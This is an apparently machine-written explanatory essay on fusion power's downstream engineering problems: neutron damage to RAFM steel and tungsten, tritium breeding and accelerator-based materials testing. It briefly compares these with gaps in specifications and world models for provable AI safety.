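# Neutron damage, tritium supply and maintenance in fusion power, and whether provable AI safety faces comparable gaps

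## What a fusion plant needs besides a burning plasma

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Fusion power is the effort to turn that energy into electricity. Most programmes use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel and heat them to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. The most common machine, the tokamak, holds the plasma in a ring-shaped chamber with strong magnetic fields.

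Most fusion research since the 1950s has focused on keeping the plasma hot and dense for long enough. A power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to make its own tritium, and robots to do repairs, because neutrons make the inner parts too radioactive for people to approach.

Provable AI safety is a much younger field than fusion. Its researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain harms, as engineers already prove properties of some software. Such a proof requires someone to write down what counts as harm and how the world around the system behaves. The field may have put off that task, as fusion put off work on its walls and fuel, but the comparison may be a bad one. Testing it takes some knowledge of both fields, and on the fusion side nearly everything follows from one reaction.

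### The path of one neutron

A deuterium nucleus has one proton and one neutron, and a tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. When they fuse, they form a helium nucleus and a free neutron. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, give the energies as 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) for the helium and 14.1 MeV for the neutron, a total of 17.6 MeV. Because momentum is conserved, the two particles fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, and at equal momentum a particle's energy is inversely proportional to its mass. Helium is four times as heavy as a neutron, so the neutron takes four fifths of the energy.

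Helium nuclei are charged, so the magnetic field holds them in the plasma, where they heat the fuel. In a burning plasma, they supply most of the heating. Neutrons have no charge, so they fly straight out with 80 percent of the fusion energy that the plant is built to collect.

*Materials Science for the Fusion Industry*, a lecture from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (Dickinson-Lomas, 2026), lists the layers a neutron meets as it leaves the plasma, from the inside out: the first wall and breeding zone, a support structure, a shield, the vacuum vessel and the magnet coils. The temperature ranges from about 2,000 °C at the innermost layer to −269 °C at the magnet coils. The first wall, the surface and structure that face the plasma, receives about 5 × 10¹⁴ neutrons of 14 MeV per square centimetre per second. The metal around the fuel in an ordinary water-cooled fission reactor receives about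 a fiftieth as many, at roughly a seventh of the energy per neutron. Some collisions knock atoms out of place, which engineers count in displacements per atom (dpa), and some leave helium inside the metal.

The breeding blanket, a thick layer that contains lithium, sits behind the first wall. According to Fundación Bankinter's *Klaus Hesch*, an account of a talk by an adviser at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the blanket makes tritium, turns the neutrons' energy into usable heat, and protects the magnets. Slowing the neutrons down takes 1 to 1.5 metres of material. That thickness hardly depends on the size of the machine, so even a compact reactor needs a bulky blanket.

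Most designers place the blanket inside the vacuum vessel, the airtight chamber around the plasma. *Modeling and analysis of the tritium fuel cycle* (Meschini, Ferry and colleagues, 2023) describes an exception, compact tokamaks like ARC, a design by the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. In these, the vessel sits inside the blanket, a large tank of molten lithium salt.

Cohen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Yinsen*, simulated the neutrons' path through a machine with a similar layout, an unbuilt 130-megawatt tokamak for ships and remote sites. Most of its designers work for Maritime Fusion, which is developing it. The simulated heat in each layer gives a good idea of where the energy goes.

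| Layer, from the plasma outward | Nuclear heating (MW) | Share of fusion power |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten first wall | 21.5 | 16.5% |
| Inner wall of the vacuum vessel | 5.1 | 3.9% |
| Salt channel between the vessel walls | 9.6 | 7.4% |
| Outer wall of the vacuum vessel | 6.2 | 4.8% |
| Main salt blanket | 61.8 | 47.5% |
| Blanket tank | 2.0 | 1.5% |
| Two shield layers | 2.4 | 1.9% |
| Magnet case and conductor | 0.007 | under 0.1% |

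The shares add up to about 83 percent, slightly more than the neutrons carried out of the plasma, because nuclear reactions in the blanket also release energy. More than half of the fusion power ends up in the salt, where the plant can use it. About a quarter ends up in the first wall and the vessel, the solid parts that must hold the machine together.

The number of neutrons drops a thousandfold or more before they reach the magnets, but those that remain still deposit about seven kilowatts of heat. The coils work at 20 kelvin, where Cohen and colleagues put the efficiency of practical coolers at about 1.5 percent, so removing that heat takes around half a megawatt of electricity. The whole plant would deliver about 25 megawatts. A thinner shield would quickly increase the electricity needed for cooling.

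### Fifty-six kilograms a year

The energy of a single reaction also determines how much tritium a plant burns. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power (10⁹ joules per second) releases about 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules over a full-power year, the operating time equivalent to one year at full power. Each reaction yields 17.6 MeV, or 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, so the plant needs 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions. Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi (2025) use the same number in *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons*, a proposal for making gold in a fusion blanket. Each reaction consumes one tritium nucleus, and a mole of tritium (6.02 × 10²³ atoms) weighs 3.016 grams, so the plant burns about 18,600 moles, or 56 kilograms. Sawan and Abdou (2005) give 55.6 kilograms in *Physics and Technology Conditions for Attaining Tritium Self-Sufficiency*.

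This figure is for fusion power, not electricity. A plant that sends one gigawatt to the grid needs about 2.8 gigawatts of heat, so *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) puts its tritium consumption at about 160 kilograms a year.

One gigawatt of fusion uses about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. Tritium barely occurs in nature, and it decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so it can't be stockpiled for long. Heavy-water fission reactors make it as a by-product, at a rate that Rutkowski and colleagues put at about 130 grams a year per gigawatt. At that rate, it would take about 430 gigawatts of these reactors to supply one gigawatt of fusion. Sawan and Abdou concluded that every deuterium-tritium machine after ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, would have to breed its own tritium.

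Fusion neutrons can breed tritium by striking lithium-6. Each fusion burns one tritium nucleus and frees one neutron, which can make at most one replacement from lithium-6. Steel absorbs some neutrons and others escape, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons to keep the tritium breeding ratio, the number of tritium atoms made per atom burned, above one.

### What plasma gain measures

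Scientific gain, the figure that usually makes the news, is the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the heating power supplied to it. It leaves out the electricity the plant uses to run itself, the wear on its walls, the source of its tritium and the months it stands idle for repairs.

A second measure, engineering gain, corrects the first of these omissions by comparing the electricity a plant sends to the grid with the electricity it uses to run itself, but it still leaves out the other three.

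*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects the best results up to August 2025. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small target of fuel, reached a scientific gain of 4.13 in April 2025. Among tokamaks, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England holds the record for energy from one experiment, 69 megajoules in 2023, at a gain of 0.37; its best gain dates from 1997. In an earlier paper, Wurzel and Hsu estimated that a practical plant would need a gain of about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers, so fusion still falls short even on gain, the field's favourite measure.

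In the same paper, Wurzel and Hsu treat energy gain, economics and social acceptance as three equally important axes, and warn readers against giving any of them too much or too little weight. Materials, the fuel cycle and ease of maintenance affect economics and social acceptance.

### What a machine-checked proof is

Formal verification means proving that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A person or a program writes the proof in a formal language. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules of logic. A proof covers every input the specification mentions, including those nobody thought to test.

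A specification for a sorting routine might require only that, for every input, the output is a list in ascending order. A routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items out of order. A proof checker would accept a correct proof of this, even though the routine returns an empty list when given 3, 1 and 2. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, but the checker verifies the proof only against the specification as written.

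For a sorting routine, most programmers would spot the gap in a minute and could fix it with one more line. It is much harder to write a precise statement about an AI system that acts in a hospital or on the internet, and a proof about such a system also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

### Headline problems and downstream problems

A programme's headline problem is the one it uses to measure its progress. For fusion, this has been plasma confinement, with gain as the measure of progress. For provable AI safety, it is producing the proofs. A downstream problem limits the result only once the headline problem is solved, so a programme can make real progress for decades without running into it.

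JET's record shot released 69 megajoules of fusion energy, which at 17.6 MeV per reaction corresponds to about an eighth of a milligram of burned tritium. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn that much in less than a tenth of a second. An experiment on JET's scale can buy its tritium, and too few neutrons hit its walls to wear them out, so neither tritium supply nor neutron damage held back the physics.

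In a design for a working plant, neutron damage to the wall can set the power level, in which case a better plasma would not raise it. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the plasma in Yinsen could run at up to 500 megawatts, although exhaust heat would be harder to remove. They chose a baseline of 130 megawatts to limit damage to the vacuum vessel. They assume that the vessel's vanadium alloy can take 35 dpa, which it reaches after 1,040 megawatt-years of fusion. That is twenty years at 130 megawatts if the plant averages 40 percent of its full output. At 500 megawatts and the same 40 percent, the vessel would last about five years.

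A downstream problem may go unattended because it is unknown, neglected or untestable, so its existence doesn't prove that anyone was careless. A neglected problem is known to specialists, but they lack the money or people to work on it, or their colleagues think it can wait. An untestable problem is one that people know of and want to work on, but no existing machine can test a solution.

The tritium problem was known by 2005, as Sawan and Abdou's paper shows, and parts of it are untestable. *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle*, a later review by Abdou and colleagues, sets out three requirements: a plant must breed enough tritium, obtain an initial supply, and handle tritium safely. The review concluded that a demonstration plant could not meet them with the current state of physics and technology. It also described its predictions for such plants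 as highly uncertain, because experiments with burning plasma were lacking. Dickinson-Lomas makes a similar complaint about materials. Particle accelerators and fission reactors can imitate some of the conditions a fusion wall faces, but there is no fusion environment to test in.

Hesch comes closer to blaming neglect. Researchers have tested many parts of the blanket separately but never together under reactor-like conditions. He expects fusion to stay thirty years away as long as research concentrates on plasma physics. He speaks for the engineering side, so one would expect him to want more money for it, and his complaint alone is not enough to show where the money should have gone.

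The line between neglected and untestable problems is blurry. If a material cannot be tested because no suitable neutron source exists, either no one could have built one or governments declined to pay for it. In the second case, the problem is untestable today because it was neglected earlier. Historians can often distinguish the two cases by checking dates and budgets.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More funding does little for a problem that nobody has noticed, and a problem that only a burning plasma can expose may have to wait for one, whatever the budget. Wall damage, tritium supply and remote repair each need to be classified this way, as do the specification and the world model in AI safety. For those two, it is not obvious which of the three labels fits, or whether writing them is a downstream problem at all.

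## What 14 MeV neutrons do to wall materials

In most designs, steel carries the load behind the first wall and throughout the breeding blanket. Nearly every national fusion programme has chosen reduced-activation ferritic-martensitic (RAFM) steel, an iron-chromium steel made without the elements that would stay radioactive longest. *Engineering the Next Generation of Industrially Scalable Fusion-Grade Steels* (Bowden, Evans and colleagues, 2025) lists the European version, EUROFER97, the Japanese version, F82H, and related Indian, Korean and Chinese steels. The latest European batch, EUROFER97-3, contains about 9 percent chromium, 1.2 percent tungsten and 0.5 percent manganese, with a little vanadium, tantalum and carbon. The rest is nearly all iron, so most neutron effects on this steel can be worked out for iron.

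### From one struck atom to a thousand displacements

The atoms of a metal sit in a regular lattice. A neutron has no charge, so the atoms' electrons barely affect it, and it travels about four centimetres through iron before it hits a nucleus. In a head-on elastic collision it can transfer at most 7 percent of its energy, because an iron nucleus is 56 times heavier. That maximum is about 970 keV for a 14.1 MeV neutron and about 140 keV for a 2 MeV neutron, which is typical of fission. Most collisions are glancing and transfer much less.

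The struck atom then ploughs into its neighbours, which hit their own neighbours in turn. Physicists call this branching chain of collisions a displacement cascade. Some of the energy goes into the metal's electrons and ends up as heat. The remainder, the damage energy, goes into knocking atoms about, and an iron atom needs about 40 electronvolts (eV) to leave its place for good. The standard formula, which Norgett, Robinson and Torrens published in 1975, gives the number of displaced atoms as

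N = 0.8 × T / (2 × E),

where T is the damage energy and E is the threshold energy. The 2 is there because an atom moving with less than twice the threshold adds nothing to the total. Either it fails to dislodge its neighbour, or it dislodges the neighbour and gets stuck in the empty site. The 0.8 corrects for the fact that atoms do not collide quite like billiard balls. A cascade in iron with 100 keV of damage energy therefore displaces 0.8 × 100,000 / (2 × 40) = 1,000 atoms.

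Kemp, in *Introduction to fusion power plant materials*, describes a cascade as leaving a core full of vacancies (empty lattice sites) inside a shell of interstitials (displaced atoms wedged between the others). Most of the interstitials fill vacancies almost at once, so few atoms stay displaced. The remaining defects move away or gather into clusters, and these clusters damage the material.

A dose in displacements per atom (dpa) counts every displacement, including those that heal within a tiny fraction of a second, so it measures exposure better than harm. Its accuracy also depends on the nuclear data used to calculate it. In *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials* (2013), Gilbert, Dudarev and colleagues recalculated the dose for a tungsten first wall with a newer data library. The result rose from about 4.5 to 14.5 dpa per full-power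 year for the same wall and neutrons. The correction for iron was smaller but not negligible, and they question whether dpa should remain the universal measure of damage.

### From wall load to dose

Designers start from the wall load, the neutron power that passes through each square metre of first wall. A load of one megawatt per square metre corresponds to 4.4 × 10¹³ neutrons of 14.1 MeV per square centimetre per second. The total flux in the wall is several times higher, because neutrons bounce back out of the blanket with less energy and cross the wall again. Gilbert and colleagues calculated a total flux of 8.25 × 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimetre per second at the most exposed point of a demonstration plant with 3 gigawatts of thermal power.

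The dose is that flux multiplied by the exposure time and by a displacement cross-section, which is the effective target area of an atom weighted by the number of atoms each hit displaces. A European review of candidate materials, *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials* (2014), gives a dose for this wall of about 18 dpa per full-power year in steel. Dividing that dose by the flux and the exposure time gives a displacement cross-section of about 690 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), whereas the nucleus itself presents a target of only about 3 barns. In a full-power year, neutrons therefore hit roughly one iron atom in thirteen, but the average atom is displaced 18 times because each atom hit goes on to displace many others in a cascade.

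Kemp sets out what the arithmetic means for two machines, using design figures from 2002.

| | ITER | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated wall load (MW·years per m²) | 0.3 | 10 |
| Displacement dose (dpa) | 3 | 120 |
| Helium (atoms per million, appm) | 30 | 1,200 |
| Planned replacement of the first wall | none | every 5 years |

Each megawatt-year per square metre of neutron exposure causes 10 displacements per atom (dpa) in ITER's stainless steel and 12 in the plant's reduced-activation ferritic-martensitic (RAFM) steel. In both steels, the neutrons produce 10 helium atoms per million atoms for each dpa.

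The table's figure of 1,200 appm of helium for a demonstration plant lies between two other estimates, both within about a quarter of it. Gilbert and colleagues found that iron in the first wall gains up to 140 appm of helium per full-power year. At 18 dpa a year, 120 dpa takes 6.7 full-power years, which would produce about 930 appm. The European review uses a higher ratio, 12 appm per dpa, which gives 1,440 appm.

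The yearly dose is less settled. The European review gives 18 dpa per full-power year, or 12 when scaled to a smaller plant of 1.8 gigawatts thermal, while Dickinson-Lomas gives 20 to 50 dpa a year for the blanket structure. Much of that spread comes from how much power designers try to put through each square metre of wall. The dose also depends on position, because the flux varies by about 20 percent either way around the first wall and falls steeply with depth.

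### Why helium sets fusion apart

Fusion and fission reactors differ less in total neutron flux than Dickinson-Lomas's figures suggest. His fiftyfold gap appears to compare all the neutrons in a fusion reactor with only the fast neutrons in a fission reactor. Gilbert and Sublet (2016), in *Scoping of material response under DEMO neutron irradiation*, count neutrons of all energies and find 5.9 × 10¹⁴ per square centimetre per second in the first wall of DEMO, the European demonstration plant. The fuel of a pressurised-water reactor gets 3.25 × 10¹⁴, and the core of Superphénix, a French fast-breeder reactor, got four times as many as DEMO's wall.

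Fusion neutrons produce far more helium in iron than fission neutrons do because they have more energy. A neutron with at least 3.7 MeV can enter an iron-56 nucleus and drive out a helium nucleus, leaving chromium-53. Most fission neutrons start with less energy than that and slow down further as they collide, whereas a fusion neutron arrives with almost four times the threshold. Gilbert and Sublet calculated about 100 appm of helium per full-power year for iron in DEMO's first wall, and 1 appm or less in three different fission reactors. A sample in a fission reactor would therefore need a century to collect the helium that a fusion wall collects in one year. Four nuclear data libraries gave DEMO values within 20 appm of an average of 130, so the contrast doesn't depend on the choice of library.

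Fusion neutrons make about five times as much hydrogen as helium in iron. Hydrogen moves easily through hot steel, and much of it escapes. Helium hardly dissolves in steel, so it collects in vacancies, in existing cavities and along the boundaries between crystal grains.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated how much helium it takes to pull those grains apart. Each helium atom in a vacancy in iron adds 2.77 eV of energy. A boundary fails when the energy of the helium on it matches the energy needed to create the two new surfaces of a crack, which happens at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ atoms per square centimetre. For grains half a micrometre across, this corresponds to about 765 appm of helium in the metal as a whole, which the first wall would reach after six full-power years. An earlier version of the calculation gave 488 appm and four years because it also counted the energy needed to create a vacancy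 for each helium atom, although irradiated steel already has plenty of vacancies.

Six years is a rough estimate. The model assumes that every helium atom reaches a grain boundary, and the helium limit it predicts is inversely proportional to grain size. EUROFER97-3 with its standard heat treatment has crystal packets about 5 micrometres across when averaged by area, ten times the size in the model. At that size, the formula gives a limit of under 80 appm, or about half a year. But larger grains trap more of the helium before it reaches a boundary, so the formula becomes too pessimistic. Experiments provide a firmer marker, showing that helium visibly changes the way irradiated steel breaks at around 400 appm. A first wall producing 140 appm a year would reach that level in about three full-power years.

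Helium concentration falls sharply with distance from the plasma. After three full-power years, the calculated helium in iron was about 400 appm at the first wall and barely 1 appm in the plate behind the blanket. Helium is therefore a problem for the parts closest to the plasma, which are the hardest to do without.

### Hardening and brittleness

Metals bend because defects in the lattice, known as dislocations, slide through it. The clusters that survive a cascade, mostly small loops of extra or missing atoms, get in the way. Kemp gives the usual formula for the increase in yield strength, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently:

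Δσ = α × M × μ × b × √(N × d).

Here N is the number of obstacles per unit volume, d is their size, and α is their strength. The other terms describe the metal. μ is its stiffness in shear, b is the length of one atomic step, and M averages over crystal directions. Because of the square root, four times as many obstacles only double the hardening.

Hardening makes steel more brittle because it raises the stress needed to stretch the steel but leaves the stress needed to crack it about the same. When the stretching stress exceeds the cracking stress, the steel snaps. Cold makes steel more brittle even without radiation, so every RAFM steel has a ductile-to-brittle transition temperature, below which it breaks with little warning. Engineers find this temperature with the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a notched bar and the machine records how much energy the bar absorbed.

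*Tensile and Charpy impact properties of EUROFER97-3 and three RAFM steels* (Chakin, Bonnekoh and colleagues, August 2026) reports the newest results. The team irradiated EUROFER97-3, F82H, and a Belgian and a French experimental steel for well over a year in BOR-60, a Russian fast reactor. The samples reached 19 to 24 dpa, some at 330 °C and some at 540 °C. The team then ran tensile and impact tests on them in a hot cell, a shielded room with remote-controlled equipment.

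At 330 °C, the yield strength of every steel rose by about 400 to 500 megapascals (MPa). Uniform elongation, the amount a sample stretches before it starts to neck at one spot, dropped below 1 percent. At 540 °C, yield strength hardly changed in most of the steels and rose by no more than 150 MPa in the French one. Uniform elongation stayed within one percentage point of its original value. The transition temperatures at 540 °C moved only modestly:

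| Steel | Dose (dpa) | Transition before (°C) | Transition after (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROFER97-3, standard heat treatment | 21.6 | −121 | −90 |
| EUROFER97-3, hotter first stage | 21.6 | −8 | −7 |
| F82H | 23.8 | −30 | −10 |
| M474 (Belgium) | 23.8 | −90 | −40 |
| L664B (France) | 23.8 | −20 | 30 |

Chakin and colleagues believe these are the first such data for RAFM steels at so high a temperature. They suspect that defects anneal away as fast as the neutrons create them, but were still awaiting confirmation from electron microscopy. Heating the steel after irradiation also undoes some of the damage. Four hours at 550 °C restored part of the toughness that one EUROFER97-3 variant had lost during irradiation at 330 °C.

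The 330 °C Charpy results are less clear. The paper gives a shift in transition temperature of about 50 °C for standard EUROFER97-3, against about 150 °C for an older batch that reached 70 dpa. It also predicts a transition temperature between 50 and 150 °C at 40 dpa. The unirradiated steel's transition temperature is −121 °C, so reaching that range would require a shift of at least 170 °C. The figures are consistent only if 50 and 150 °C are transition temperatures that the paper has mislabelled as shifts.

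A rule of thumb from Kemp supports the same conclusion. Below about 400 °C, the transition temperature rises by 0.33 to 0.7 °C for every MPa of hardening, so hardening of 400 to 500 MPa would raise it by 130 to 350 °C. If this is right, a EUROFER97 wall that ran at 330 °C for 20 dpa would still be tough while hot but brittle at room temperature, when robots move the wall during a shutdown.

### Swelling, creep and the usable temperature range

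Dislocations attract interstitials slightly more strongly than vacancies, so an irradiated metal slowly builds up a surplus of vacancies. These can merge into cavities, which make the metal swell. Helium makes it easier for a cavity to form, because gas pressure stops a small cavity from closing under surface tension. The pressure needed is twice the surface energy divided by the radius. With the Gilbert model's surface energy for iron, about 2.4 joules per square metre, a cavity one nanometre in radius needs nearly 5 gigapascals, or 47,000 atmospheres, to stay open. Once a cavity is large enough, it grows by collecting vacancies, even without the gas pressure.

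RAFM steel swells less than the stainless steel of most existing machines because its atoms stack differently. Slides from a keynote talk by the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA, 2025) give rates of 1 percent per dpa for the face-centred cubic lattice of stainless steel and 0.2 percent for the body-centred cubic lattice of RAFM steel once swelling is under way. After another 50 dpa, a stainless component would have grown by half its volume and a RAFM component by about a tenth, which is still too much for parts that must fit together to within millimetres. ITER can use stainless steel because its damage stops at 3 dpa.

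Creep is slow, permanent stretching under a load that would not deform the metal at once. Hot steel creeps even without radiation. Under irradiation, steel also creeps at lower temperatures, because loops form preferentially on crystal planes perpendicular to the load, and each loop adds a sliver of material in the direction of the load.

Dickinson-Lomas gives a temperature range for each kind of damage as a fraction of the metal's melting point. For iron, which melts at 1,811 kelvin, the ranges are as follows.

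| Damage | Dose at which it starts (dpa) | Temperature range in iron |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening and embrittlement | 0.1 | below 450 °C |
| Irradiation creep | 10 | below 540 °C |
| Swelling from voids | 10 | 270 to 810 °C |
| Segregation of alloying elements | 10 | 270 to 810 °C |
| Helium embrittlement at high temperature | 10 | above 630 °C |

Steel suffers some kind of damage at every temperature in the table, so designers look for the range in which it lasts longest. Hardening starts a hundred times earlier than any other kind of damage, so they try to avoid it first. The BOR-60 samples hardened at 330 °C but not at 540 °C. In earlier tests cited by Chakin and colleagues, irradiation at 400 and 450 °C to doses of up to 16 dpa shifted the transition temperature only slightly. The lower limit therefore lies between 330 and 400 °C, and designers usually put it at about 350 °C. Ordinary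 creep sets the upper limit. A blanket needs to hold its load for more than 35,000 hours, according to Dickinson-Lomas, and EUROFER97 can do that only up to about 550 °C.

That leaves a usable range of about 200 degrees. The two leading European blanket designs, one cooled by helium and one by water, would use steel between about 325 and 550 °C, so their coldest parts would be at temperatures where the steel embrittles. Water at around 300 °C, as in today's fission plants, keeps the steel at those temperatures. Helium can run hotter, which also makes the turbines more efficient, but it pushes the steel towards its creep limit. The estimate of the usable range comes from tests with fission neutrons. If helium formed in the steel adds to the hardening, as many researchers expect at higher doses, the lower limit rises and the range shrinks.

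### Choosing elements for their afterlife

Neutrons also make the steel radioactive, and a few minor ingredients determine how long it stays that way. Iron itself is fairly harmless over centuries. Conventional high-temperature steels contain molybdenum and niobium for strength, and neutrons turn both into radioactive isotopes that last for thousands of years. From the late 1970s, metallurgists replaced molybdenum with tungsten and niobium with tantalum, which strengthen steel in a similar way, and cut nickel, copper and other impurities as far as they could.

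The usual target is for the steel to qualify for shallow burial, which under US rules means that its radioactivity falls to an acceptable level within 100 to 500 years. Each element has a concentration limit. Designers divide each element's actual concentration by its limit and require the results to add up to no more than one. According to Kemp, niobium may not exceed about 2.4 to 3.5 parts per million by weight and molybdenum 31 to 37. Nickel is allowed at 15 percent or more. Recycling the steel after a century would require far stricter limits, such as niobium below 0.1 parts per million.

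EUROFER97-3 is close to the limit. Chakin and colleagues list 21 parts per million of molybdenum, which alone uses about 60 percent of the allowance. They could establish only that the steel contains less than 4 parts per million of niobium, and a real value near 4 would put it over the limit. The delivery specification allows 50 parts per million of niobium, at least fourteen times too much. Whether a given batch passes therefore depends on niobium at about the lowest concentration the laboratory could measure, and steelmakers would have to control it in thousands of tonnes of metal.

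"Reduced activation" refers to lower radioactivity in the centuries after shutdown and makes little difference in the first weeks. Gilbert and Sublet calculated the gamma dose rate from a range of elements 12 days after two full-power years in DEMO's first wall. Of the elements that give off significant gamma rays, only silicon fell below 10 millisieverts an hour, the usual limit for recycling by remote handling. Iron and tungsten stayed above it, so robots must do the repairs whichever steel a designer picks.

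### Tungsten armour

Steel cannot face the plasma directly in the hottest places, so most designs cover it with a thin layer of another material. *Plasma-facing materials for fusion energy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the choice of material has changed. The Princeton Large Torus, an American tokamak, used tungsten until 1978, when its operators switched to graphite because stray tungsten atoms were cooling the plasma. Carbon, however, eroded and trapped tritium. ITER's designers chose beryllium in the 1990s, but it melts too easily and swells under neutrons, and ITER switched to tungsten in 2023.

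Tungsten melts at about 3,400 °C, conducts heat well and makes very little helium, about 4 appm in a full-power year. But it is brittle below a transition temperature that Li and colleagues put at about 600 kelvin (some 330 °C) and Dickinson-Lomas puts above 700 °C. The value depends heavily on how the metal was made and tested, and irradiation raises it. Tungsten also recrystallises at around 1,200 °C and loses toughness. Kemp lists 550 to 700 °C as the operating temperature of tungsten armour in a demonstration plant. That armour would start out ductile by the lower estimate but brittle by the higher one, in which case its designers would have to treat it as a ceramic tile and let the metal behind it carry the load.

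The neutrons also change the armour's composition. A tungsten nucleus that captures a neutron often decays into rhenium, the next element in the periodic table, and rhenium can capture another neutron and become osmium. A little rhenium makes tungsten more ductile, but too much of it, together with osmium, can form hard, brittle particles called sigma phase.

Estimates of how much rhenium forms in tungsten differ by a factor of five or more. Gilbert and colleagues calculated about 2 percent rhenium after three full-power years in the first wall and 0.6 percent in part of the divertor, the exhaust region where the plasma sheds its heat and helium. Dickinson-Lomas says that tungsten will be 18 percent rhenium and 3 percent osmium after 50 dpa. Reaching 50 dpa would take about three and a half full-power years at 14.5 dpa a year, the newer Gilbert figure for tungsten, or about five and a half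 at 9 dpa a year, the most that the European review expects for tungsten armour in its smaller plant. Over those periods, the Gilbert figures for rhenium imply 2 to 4 percent.

Part of the explanation may be that tungsten absorbs neutrons very strongly at certain energies. Atoms near the surface absorb those neutrons and shield the atoms behind them, so a calculation that ignores this shielding overstates the rhenium. The amount of rhenium also depends on what surrounds the tungsten, since materials that slow neutrons down increase neutron capture. Gilbert (2016), in *Spatial heterogeneity of tungsten transmutation in a fusion device*, showed that these local surroundings strongly affect the result, which the usual method of averaging over large, uniform blocks of material misses. Probably no single rhenium figure applies to all the tungsten in a fusion plant, and a designer would need one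 for each component.

### Other candidates

Several materials could in principle operate over a wider temperature range than RAFM steel. The most closely related is oxide-dispersion-strengthened (ODS) steel, which contains oxide particles a few nanometres across. The particles slow creep, and their surfaces trap helium at many sites inside the grains, away from the grain boundaries. Developers hope to use ODS steel at 600 to 650 °C. But most ODS steels are less tough than ordinary RAFM steel even before irradiation, they also harden under irradiation, and Dickinson-Lomas rates their technological readiness as low.

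Vanadium alloys, like the one in the Yinsen design, tolerate helium better. In the Gilbert model, vanadium takes 37 full-power years to reach the helium level at which its grains separate, compared with six for iron. But vanadium alloys become brittle when irradiated at low temperatures, and hardly any industry outside fusion uses them.

Silicon carbide reinforced with silicon carbide fibres could work at 1,000 °C, but manufacturers cannot yet form it into complicated shapes, and fusion neutrons make far more helium in it than in iron. A good structural material can also be incompatible with the lithium compound the blanket needs, which is another reason RAFM steel remains the default.

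UKAEA's *UK Fusion Materials Roadmap 2.0* (2025), which draws on more than 100 British researchers, lists near-term goals that include steels or vanadium alloys for 650 °C and silicon carbide for 1,000 °C, all at industrial scale.

Researchers can test displacement damage in RAFM steel without a fusion environment, and their main finding is that the steel must stay hot. Europe's planners now want the first set of DEMO blankets to last about 20 dpa and the next set 40 to 50 dpa, down from 120 dpa in the 2002 figures. The August 2026 results cover the first of these doses at both ends of the temperature range, and samples are on their way to 40 dpa.

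The BOR-60 samples contain almost no helium, whereas at 12 appm per dpa the first blankets would collect about 240 appm near the plasma. The second set would collect 480 to 600 appm, past the 400 appm at which steel starts to break differently. Until a neutron source with a fusion-like spectrum, such as IFMIF-DONES, is running, nobody can produce displacement damage and helium in the right proportion in pieces of ordinary RAFM steel large enough for mechanical tests. *State of the art, gaps, and prospects in fusion materials theory* (Reali, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial pressure now requires prototypes to be designed against radiation damage before the relevant data exist, and that computer models will have to make up for the missing data.

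## Testing materials before a fusion reactor exists

Engineers need to know how wall steel behaves after years of exposure to 14 MeV neutrons before they can build a fusion plant, but only a working fusion plant produces enough of those neutrons to test it. Fission engineers had an easier start because small research reactors produced much the same neutrons as a power station.

ITER will not expose its steel to enough neutrons to test materials for DEMO. Królas, Ibarra and colleagues (2024), in *IFMIF-DONES*, estimate that the steel will receive about 1 dpa over the machine's whole life, less than the 3 dpa in Kemp's older design figures. They expect 20 to 50 dpa in DEMO. Europe has therefore decided to produce the neutrons with a particle accelerator, the International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility – DEMO-Oriented Neutron Source (IFMIF-DONES), which a consortium is building at Escúzar,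 a small town near Granada in Spain.

### Fusion-like neutrons from an accelerator

The accelerator will fire deuterons (deuterium nuclei, each a loosely bound proton and neutron) at a curtain of flowing liquid lithium. In a reaction called stripping, which often happens when a deuteron passes close to a lithium nucleus, the nucleus captures the proton and the neutron flies on with roughly half the deuteron's energy. The deuterons arrive with 40 MeV, but many slow down in the lithium before they react, so the neutron energies form a broad peak around 14 MeV rather than 20 MeV. Some reactions with lithium also release energy, so a few neutrons reach 55 MeV, an energy that no neutron in a fusion plant has.

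The beam current is 125 milliamps, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ deuterons per second. Królas and colleagues expect about 10¹⁷ neutrons per second, so about one deuteron in eight yields a neutron. Most of the beam's five megawatts ends up as heat, in a spot that can be as small as 10 by 5 centimetres. That heat would soon destroy any solid target, but the lithium can withstand it because it keeps moving. At the planned flow of 100 litres per second, five megawatts would warm the lithium by about 25 degrees on average.

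Just behind the lithium, the flux reaches about 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre per second, slightly more than Gilbert and colleagues calculated for the most exposed point of a demonstration plant. The design goals are 20 dpa in 2.5 years in a volume of 300 cubic centimetres, and 50 dpa in 3.5 years in 100 cubic centimetres. If those are calendar years, the goals equal about 11 and 20 dpa per full-power year at the planned availability of 70 percent. Estimates for DEMO's wall are 12 to 18 dpa per full-power year, so the facility would damage steel about as fast as the plant.

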